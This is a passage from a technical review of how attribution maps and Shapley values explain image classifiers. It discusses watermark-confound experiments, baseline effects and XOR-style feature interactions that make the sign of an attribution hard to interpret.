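Learning $x_2$ first leaves the expected score unchanged, because the noise alone is uninformative. Learning it after $x_1$ raises the expected score from 0.6 to 1, because the actual noise is smaller than the roughly 2.4 expected given $x_1 = 3$. Averaging these changes, 0 and 0.4, gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of +0.2. The conditional calculation therefore also gives the suppressor a nonzero value in this example, but that value reflects how $x_2$ helps to interpret $x_1$, not what the model does with $x_2$.

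Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. They favour the interventional calculation in their credit-risk example, where an applicant wants to know how the model would respond to a change, and the conditional one in an example from biology, where the aim is to learn about the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) explains that the interventional calculation often tests combinations of features that never occur in practice, while the conditional one inherits any errors in the estimated relationships between features.

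A map also describes only one trained network. When features carry overlapping information, two training runs with different random seeds may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful to each model and stable across training runs. If a region is negative for one network, another network that performs equally well may hardly use it.

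### Watermarks that attract attribution whatever the network learned

Calling a region evidence about the class assumes that the map reflects what the network learned from its training data. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue to the class. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the photographs in each class. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starting points.

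The table shows how well the networks separated dogs from cats, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
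| Without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded images relied on the watermark, because they did much worse when the watermark stopped being a clue. The networks trained on balanced images performed about equally well on all three sets. If attribution maps reflected this difference, they should have assigned much more attribution to the watermark in the first group.

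Clark and colleagues made maps with deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of relevance propagation. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was typically about 2 when the image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training images were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network, also highlighted the watermark.

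A second study, with 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, changed the lightness of whole images instead. Networks trained on data where lightness predicted the class fell from an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.64 when it no longer did. Yet for every attribution method except deconvolution, the share of attribution given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mostly on salience (how strongly a structure stands out in the image) and are largely independent of the network. Their comparison between confounded and balanced training is good evidence that a strong attribution does not establish whether a feature was informative. But their results do not fully support the claim that attributions are largely independent of the network. Networks trained on images without watermarks did worse when a watermark appeared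 mostly on dogs, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.85. The watermark evidently affected their scores, and probably lowered the score for "dog" in many cases. Some attribution to the watermark would then correctly describe the network, even though the training data contained no information about watermarks.

Part of the effect may also come from the baseline. The researchers repeated the watermark study with inverted colour values, giving bright pixels low numbers and dark pixels high ones. The networks performed as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less attribution than its surroundings would normally get. Relevance propagation implicitly compares each pixel with zero, which was black in the original experiment and white in the inverted one. A bright watermark is far from black and close to white, so this change is expected.

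The study does not test signs, because the researchers took absolute values before measuring. It also used one type of network and each method's default settings. Its results are relevant to how strongly a region appears to oppose a prediction. A patch may be deep blue because it is bright or has sharp edges, rather than because the training data linked it to another class.

An analyst needs labelled data as well as a map to show that a region's content is evidence against a class. The simplest check is whether the content appears less often in images of that class than in others. In the noise example, the average of $x_2$ is the same for both classes, which shows that it is uninformative on its own. Clark and colleagues note that combining a model with tests of individual features in this way can separate suppressors from informative features. They also warn against "correcting" a network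 just because it uses a watermark. If the network is only subtracting the watermark from the object behind it, preventing this could make the network less accurate.

A causal claim needs still more support. Labelled data might show that a skin marking is rarer in patients with a disease, but not that the marking protects against it. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions describe causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

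### "This region opposes the prediction on its own"

An attribution map gives each feature one number, but a feature's effect may depend on other features. For example, *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) discusses a film review that a model classifies as negative. The word "not" is important to that classification, although it expresses no sentiment by itself.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) studied such dependence in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, using artificial data built from the logical relations AND, OR and XOR. With two inputs, XOR is true when exactly one of them is on. The table compares XOR with a model that adds up separate effects, $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$.

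| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | XOR score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both inputs are on, and the method represents an unknown input by averaging over its two possible values. Both models score 0 here and ½ on average, and each input has a Shapley value of −¼ in both. In the additive model, each input lowers the score by ½ whether the other is on or off. In the XOR model, $x_1$ lowers the score from 1 to 0 when $x_2$ is on but raises it from 0 to 1 when $x_2$ is off. Neither input in the XOR model opposes the score on its own, but the map cannot show this because its values are the same for both models.

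A feature can have a negative value even when it has no effect in the image being explained. Take the score $1 - x_1 x_2$, with $x_1$ on and $x_2$ off. Because $x_2$ is off, the score is 1 whether $x_1$ is on or off. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is still −⅛, because switching $x_1$ on lowers the average score while $x_2$ is unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) shows that a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction in this logical sense can have the largest Shapley value, and that the sign of the value does not show whether the feature is relevant.

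Schwenke and Atzmueller tested 14 attribution methods on 21 datasets, using small convolutional networks and transformers. They wrote the rules that determined each answer, so they knew which inputs were needed, and they added other inputs that never mattered. Their main results use only networks that classified every test case correctly. A method failed on a case if it ranked a needed input below one that never mattered. Integrated gradients failed least often, in 25% of cases, and Grad-CAM++ most often, in 53%. All the methods had trouble with data that included XOR.

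They also tried three ways of treating negative values: leaving them unchanged, setting them to zero, and taking absolute values. Integrated gradients identified needed inputs best with absolute values, which suggests that some of its negative inputs were necessary for the answer. DeepLIFT did best with negative values set to zero. The comparison tested whether the network needed an input, not whether the input lowered the score, so it doesn't show that either method's signs are wrong. It does show that a negative value doesn't reliably mean the network could have done without the input.

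One response is to calculate values for pairs of inputs. For two regions, the interaction is

$$S(\text{both}) - S(\text{only the first}) - S(\text{only the second}) + S(\text{neither}).$$

With both inputs on and a baseline of zero, the value for the pair is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for XOR, and 0 − ½ − ½ + 1 = 0 for the additive model. Schwenke and Atzmueller found some practical benefit from using pairs. They averaged the attributions across each dataset and used them as weights to predict the network's answers. Weights for pairs of inputs matched the network better than weights for single inputs with all 14 methods, and with integrated gradients the match rose from 50% to 63%. Some of this gain may come from having more weights, which makes a model more flexible. Pairs are also not always enough, since an XOR of several inputs can require a value for the whole group.

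Schwenke and Atzmueller think that XOR is uncommon in photographs, where a dog rarely rules out a cat. If they are right, the sign will often be less fragile in photographs than in the table. However, *Sum-of-Parts* proves that one value per feature cannot represent even some very simple functions, while values for groups of features can.

For a single image, a negative Shapley value supports the claim that adding the region lowers the score on average over the combinations the method considered. A negative occlusion value supports the claim that the region lowers the score when the rest of the image is in place. Neither value alone shows that the region opposes the prediction on its own. An analyst can test this by replacing the region again after replacing the regions most likely to interact with it, such as the rest of the same object. If the region lowers the score each time, the claim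 is reasonable for those combinations. If the effect disappears or reverses, an accurate description includes both regions, such as "the beak lowers the score for 'goldfinch' when the wing is visible".
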